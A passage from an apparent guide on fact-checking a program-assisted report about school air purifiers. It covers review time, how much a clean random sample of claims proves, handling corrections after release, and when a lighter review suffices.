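| Total | | 56 |

One person checking all 200 claims against their sources, at 15 minutes each, would need 50 hours. The layered review therefore saves no time, but it would find more problems. If the lone reader caught three-quarters of the errors, ten would remain, compared with three after the layered review, and nobody would have asked whether the trial applied to the district. The estimate of three depends on catch rates that are mostly guesses, and more errors would remain if the program, the checker and the outside reviewer shared a blind spot.

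The time estimates may also be too low. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, including three rounds of reconsidering verdicts. That is at least 25 minutes per claim, and at that rate 200 claims would take about 85 hours.

Their figures support giving the checker less time for claims that arrive with evidence. In the first round, the specialists worked without help. In the next, they looked only at claims where a program's answer differed from theirs and came with reasons, and each claim took just over half as long. In the last two rounds, each took about 30 percent as long. The specialists were faster partly because they had already read the reports.

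### What a clean sample of 60 claims proves

At the end, someone who hasn't worked on the report checks a random sample of 60 of the 200 claims against primary sources to estimate how many errors are left. The sample has to come from the final text, and the checker again can't see the earlier verdicts.

If a share p of the claims is faulty, the chance that 60 randomly chosen claims are all sound is about:

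> (1 − p)⁶⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 0.049. If 4.9 percent or more of the claims were faulty, a sample with no errors would turn up at most one time in twenty. The editor can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit.

The formula assumes a very long report, but 60 claims are nearly a third of this one, so the upper limit is slightly lower. If nine of the 200 claims were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be 3.7 percent, and if eight were faulty, it would be 5.4 percent. A clean sample therefore means, with 95 percent confidence, that at most eight claims, or 4 percent, are faulty.

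Showing that a report is almost free of errors takes far more work. To establish with the same confidence that no more than two of the 200 claims are faulty, a reviewer would have to check 126 of them and find no errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take more than 31 hours.

A good report can also fail the test. If three errors remain in the district's report, the chance of a clean sample is only 34 percent. If the sample contains one error, the upper limit from the simple formula rises to about 7.7 percent, and the editor has to decide whether that is acceptable.

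An editor who corrects the error and keeps drawing new samples until one is clean can no longer claim 95 percent confidence. If the true error rate stays at 5 percent, two attempts have a 9 percent chance of producing at least one clean sample of 60. An editor who wants to allow two attempts should plan for them from the start and use 72 claims each time.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample, which is unlikely given how the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did when working alone. If the checker recognised 60 percent of errors, a clean sample would show only that the error rate was below about 8 percent. Errors that the checker can't recognise, such as those from a mistaken source that everyone trusts, will be missed however large the sample is.

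The limit also doesn't distinguish a wrong street address from a wrong safety warning, so the checker and the outside reviewer look at all 20 of the important claims that the program passed instead of sampling them. The sample can't reveal a missing study either.

### Corrections after release

Six months after the school board's vote, the researchers who ran the absence trial might publish a correction. Someone at the district would then have to hear about it, decide whether it matters and tell the people who used the report.

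Huang and colleagues have a procedure for revising verdicts that a reviewer could adapt. They publish each claim in their benchmark with its verdict and the reasons for it. A program that reaches a different verdict has to submit evidence, which an auditor compares with the recorded reasons. Accepted changes go into a new numbered version with a log of changes. Experts re-examine the benchmark when more than 5 percent of the verdicts have changed, because many small revisions could gradually fit it to the tendencies of the programs that proposed them.

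For the purifier report, 5 percent is ten claims. The editor could treat an eleventh correction as a sign that the whole report needs another review. A single correction might be enough if the recommendation depends on the corrected claim.

If the trial's figure changes, the editor can use the claim records to list every claim that cites the trial and recheck those. The published note should give the old and new wording and say whether the recommendation still stands. It should also go to everyone who received the report, since people who have already read it have no reason to open it again. Reports of errors should go directly to the editor, not only to the analyst who produced the text, given what happened when *Der Spiegel* readers sent their doubts to Relotius.

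Some claims go out of date even when nobody made a mistake. The price of replacement filters, for example, may be right in March and wrong in September. The editor can set a date to recheck such claims and warn readers not to rely on them after that date.

### When a lighter review is enough

At $50 an hour, 56 hours of review cost $2,800. The purifiers cost $200,000, so the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wasted purchase by more than 1.4 percentage points. That seems likely because the most important trial took place in a smoky city.

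If the district only wanted to try purifiers in three classrooms, the purifiers would cost about $2,000, less than the full review. The trial would also show whether they were too noisy. Instead of doing the full review, the analyst could run the program and open the sources for the two or three claims that would change the decision.

Between these extremes, a reviewer might spend five hours on the ten most important claims and another five on a random sample of 20. If none of the 20 is faulty, the error rate is probably below about 14 percent. That is a weak guarantee for a published report, but it may be enough for a background paper that someone else will check before acting on it.

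Reviewers can also save time by leaving some disagreements with the program unresolved, but accuracy falls sharply if they leave too many. Huang and colleagues used their data to simulate specialists who reconsidered only some of the disputed verdicts. Reconsidering three-quarters of them instead of all lowered the final accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while reconsidering a quarter lowered it by nearly 15.

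A short report may still need a full review if an error could injure someone or if the decision would be hard to reverse. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a system that scores the quality of its sources and records where they disagree, but can't fully prevent its citations from drifting from those sources. The paper recommends that people check the results before using them in medicine, law, finance or other high-stakes work. A two-page summary of drug doses would qualify for a full review even if it contained only 15 claims. With so few, a pharmacist could check every one against its primary source instead of sampling.
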